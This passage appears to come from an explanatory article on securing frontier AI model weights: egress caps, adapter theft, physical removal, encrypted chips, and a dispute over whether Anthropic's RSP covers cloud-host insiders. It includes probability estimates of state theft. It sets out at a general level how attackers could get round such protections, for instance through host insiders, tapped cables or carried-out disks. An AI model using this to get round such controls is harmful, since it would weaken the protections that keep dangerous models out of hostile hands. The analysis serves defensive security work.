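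Adapters such as LoRAs are almost as easy to take. If the base model is free to download, a thief who takes the adapter has the whole fine-tuned model. An adapter for a closed model is useless without that model's much larger weights, which the cap still protects.

Customers can adapt some closed models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. A customer who stole another's adapter would still need Haiku's weights to run it on their own machines. However, Anthropic does not require its stricter security protections for Haiku, because it is less capable than Anthropic's larger models.

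An organisation with a valuable adapter for an open model could keep it on a few isolated machines and impose a waiting period on every export.

### Physical removal

Someone who carries a disk out of the building avoids the network cap. Guards, searches and cameras are best at preventing this kind of theft. The thief has to be there in person or recruit someone who works there, and cannot disconnect and try again from another country if something goes wrong.

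Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk but not in a running machine, because the chips need them in readable form. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt the weights only internally, encrypt whatever they send to one another, and resist tampering. An intruder who took over the surrounding computer, or tapped a cable between two chips, would then see only encrypted data. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do part of this but depend on a separate processor for some of the protection. Adding the missing features to new chip designs takes years.

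Anthropic is giving physical security more attention as it builds its own data centres. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of these sites and the security of the machines inside them. But its prototype of an isolated environment did not focus on the physical protection such an environment would need.

### The dispute over cloud companies

Much of the computing for the best models takes place in data centres that the developers don't own. In February 2026, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each host is another place where a thief could look for the weights. The August report warns that this problem will grow as Anthropic adds computing from providers whose security varies.

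Using the same weights for a public and a restricted model adds to the risk. ai.rud.is reports that the generally available Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use, have identical weights but different filters. A thief who copied Fable 5 from any site would also have Mythos 5, without either model's filters.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its set of public safety commitments, promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka thinks these have to include teams at the hosting companies. He thinks Anthropic probably couldn't stop those teams and was therefore probably breaking its policy.

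An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did not cover this threat, and pointed to a revision from May 2025. According to Anthropic's published revision history, that change excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its security standard should stop. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic also requires its hosts to have security controls equivalent to its own.

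Habryka answered that "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors, not the staff of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The definition allows both readings because it covers insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, and does not specify who employs them. Habryka's reading seems closer to the usual meaning of "insiders", but some employees of a cloud company could fit the rest of the definition.

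If the employee's reading is right, Anthropic complied with its policy only because the policy never covered hosts, so its compliance doesn't show that the weights are safe. Another participant objected that Habryka had not described a specific attack that would get past the existing protections. As this person understood it, the weights run in locked-down hardware that receives the keys only when needed. The objection is fair, but outsiders can't confirm that every host works this way.

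An egress cap does little against a host that decides to steal the weights, because the host owns the cables. It can still help against a single dishonest technician if the host and the developer each run their own counter and neither can change the other's. Large cloud companies have a strong commercial reason not to steal from their customers, but that reason does not apply to an employee who secretly works for a foreign government.

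### Could a leading state be kept out for two years?

If the SL5 project keeps to its schedule, data centres that could stop the most capable states will not be ready until 2028 or 2029. Until then, developers will run very valuable models in places that such a state could probably break into. In August, Anthropic said that neither it nor any other leading developer could reliably stop states with new methods of attack.

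A sceptic can reasonably argue that no measure will keep a file secret for two years while thousands of machines are using it. A state can try many routes at once and needs only one to work. If it has a 5 percent chance of success each month, the weights have only a 29 percent chance of staying secret for two years. To raise that to 90 percent, the developer would have to reduce the monthly chance of theft to about 0.4 percent.

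Some people think the most capable states have already stolen model weights. Lindner told Fortune in an interview about the Mythos incident that if a random online group could get access, China must already have it. This is a guess, and using a model through someone else's account is much easier than copying its weights.

A developer may not need to protect one model for two years, though. Free models have recently caught up with the best closed ones in four to ten months. With the same 5 percent monthly risk, the weights have a 60 percent chance of staying secret for ten months and an 81 percent chance for four. Delay can improve these odds. If a state needs six months to reach the weights and the cap makes copying them take another three, it gets the model after nine months, when free models may have nearly caught up. This argument is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that free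 models still lack after ten months.

Delay also helps against attackers who are less capable or less determined. Anthropic's security standard aims to stop criminals, corporate spies and states whose broad attacks don't single the company out. Many of them would give up or make a mistake during a theft that took months. A leading state might not give up, but a tight cap could push it towards recruiting an employee or sending someone into the building, which would put its agents at greater risk of arrest.
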